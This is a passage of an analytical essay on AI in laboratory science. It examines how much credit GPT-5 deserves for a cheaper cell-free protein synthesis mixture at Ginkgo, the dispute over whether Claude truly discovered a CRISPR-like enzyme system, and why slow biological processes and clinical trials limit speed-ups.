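| 1 | 32 | results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | internet access, a computer, the best published recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | more results, similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

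The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures in six months. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.) In test tubes, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more per litre. Ginkgo Bioworks says the improved mixture is now on sale.

GPT-5 deserves a good deal of the credit. It suggested several useful ingredients, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before anyone showed it the paper whose authors had relied on them. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, although software had already rejected many designs that the robots couldn't carry out. (One of the flawed plates contained nothing but two sugars in every well.)

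But some of the 40% came from work by people. The cost of a litre of the mixture fell by about $390, from $1,676 to about $1,280, and around $330 of this came from using less cell extract and DNA. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have chosen these reductions, because Smith and colleagues list the same amounts of both for all mixtures unless otherwise noted. It did, however, find mixtures that worked well with less of both. The baseline is also a published figure from another laboratory, so if Ginkgo's cell extract was better, that is part of the 40% too.

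The largest jump came in round 3, when the researchers gave GPT-5 its new tools and improved the DNA and cell extract at the same time. Like the factory operators who always raised temperature and pressure together, they can't tell from their records how much each change contributed. Rerunning the old designs with the new extract would have helped separate the effects.

GPT-5 chose its own experiments, but the results didn't always show what caused what. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre for mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, and 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 had decided which mixtures got spermidine, and may have added it to ones that were better in other ways. Smith and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations are plausible but need further experiments.

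GPT-5's early notes flagged a problem with the measurements, with yields from identical mixtures on the same plate typically varying by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and changed others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. This reduced the typical variation to 17%, an improvement that would have required over five times as many wells if done by averaging repeated measurements. Optimists hope such laboratories will work this way, with the AI flagging bad data and people fixing the process that produced them.

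Averaging could not have fixed the difference between plates and test tubes. The mixture that produced 3.04 grams per litre in a tube produced only 0.29 in a small plate well, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Another mixture, almost as cheap in tubes, produced 0.72 in the wells, so anyone relying on the plates alone would have ranked the two quite differently. The robots screened thousands of mixtures in the wells, and people then had to test the best ones in tubes by hand.

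OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one system, and that the work needed human oversight. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the good mixtures on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

### Who found the enzyme

A laboratory can also look for discoveries in measurements made by others. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

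About 950 copies of Claude spent 21.5 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes and wrote reports on the 20 most promising systems. One copy noticed a long row of repeated DNA in a virus that infects bacteria. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR and sit beside a reverse transcriptase gene, along with a second gene of unknown function. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

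The virus's genome had been public since 2021. Its discoverers had identified the enzyme but not described the repeats or the neighbouring gene, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). This fits the objection that Amodei underrates existing data, because nobody had to sequence anything new.

Infobae also describes a test in which Anthropic gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models. When the researchers pasted it directly into the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When they supplied the same DNA in files, along with analysis tools, one model's success rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat.

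Nobody knows what the system does. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats are copied into short pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell, but they have not shown that the system edits genes. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Finding out will take experiments, and people still carry out all of them.

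Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same sequences in 2022 and had worked on them for four years without publishing, and that he had shared the findings with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He also said that Claude could access parts of his research files, including project folders and messages (Sabah, *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası*, 2026).

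Mestre says he can't prove that his data played any part. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says it is more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and used prepared data to steer Claude towards them, though he has offered no evidence for that either. Other biologists have made a milder version of this point. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and notes that four of the study's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

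Several people may have supplied information that Anthropic credits to Claude in its headline. The biologists who sequenced the virus certainly did, and the scientists who told the agents to look at reverse transcriptases narrowed the search enormously. It is unknown whether Mestre's files added anything. They weren't necessary for finding patterns of this kind, because a team that included Stanford researchers used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, and reported them in the same week.

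Anthropic could test whether Claude needed Mestre's work by repeating the search with a model that finished training before he shared any drafts and had no access to his files. If that model found the repeats, Claude didn't need his work. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model might just be less capable. Anthropic could also give the agents a much vaguer instruction, such as to look for anything odd in viral DNA, and see whether they still found the repeats.

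### Waiting for cells and patients

Most of GPT-5's reactions at Ginkgo took 20 hours. Six rounds, one after another, therefore needed at least five days, but the project lasted about 180. The rest went on everything else, including preparing ingredients, improving the liquid handling and waiting for machines. Better planning and more robots could remove much of that, and in principle the same six rounds could have finished up to 36 times sooner. (Some of the remaining work, such as preparing and loading the ingredients, would also need robots with better hands.)

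More machines would not have shortened the five days. A better AI might have shortened them by finishing in three rounds instead of six or by finding a faster reaction. Some of Ginkgo's plates took only six hours when shaken. Amodei's factor of ten looks low for this kind of biology.

Gathering data quickly looks much harder when the process being studied is slow. A laboratory mouse lives for about two years, so a drug that is supposed to extend its life takes about that long to test, however many mice the laboratory has.

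Enrolling more patients can speed up a clinical trial, but only up to a point. Suppose 2% of cancer patients relapse each year, and a trial needs 100 relapses to show whether a drug works. That takes about five years with 1,000 patients and about six months with 10,000. But a six-month trial can't show whether the protection lasts for five years, however many patients it enrolls.

An AI might avoid this delay by finding an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that predicts who will relapse years later. Later trials could then measure the protein instead of waiting for relapses. The evidence might already exist if someone kept blood samples from old trials and recorded what happened to the patients. But the link between the protein and relapse might not hold for a new kind of drug, so someone would still have to follow at least one group of patients for the full five years to check.
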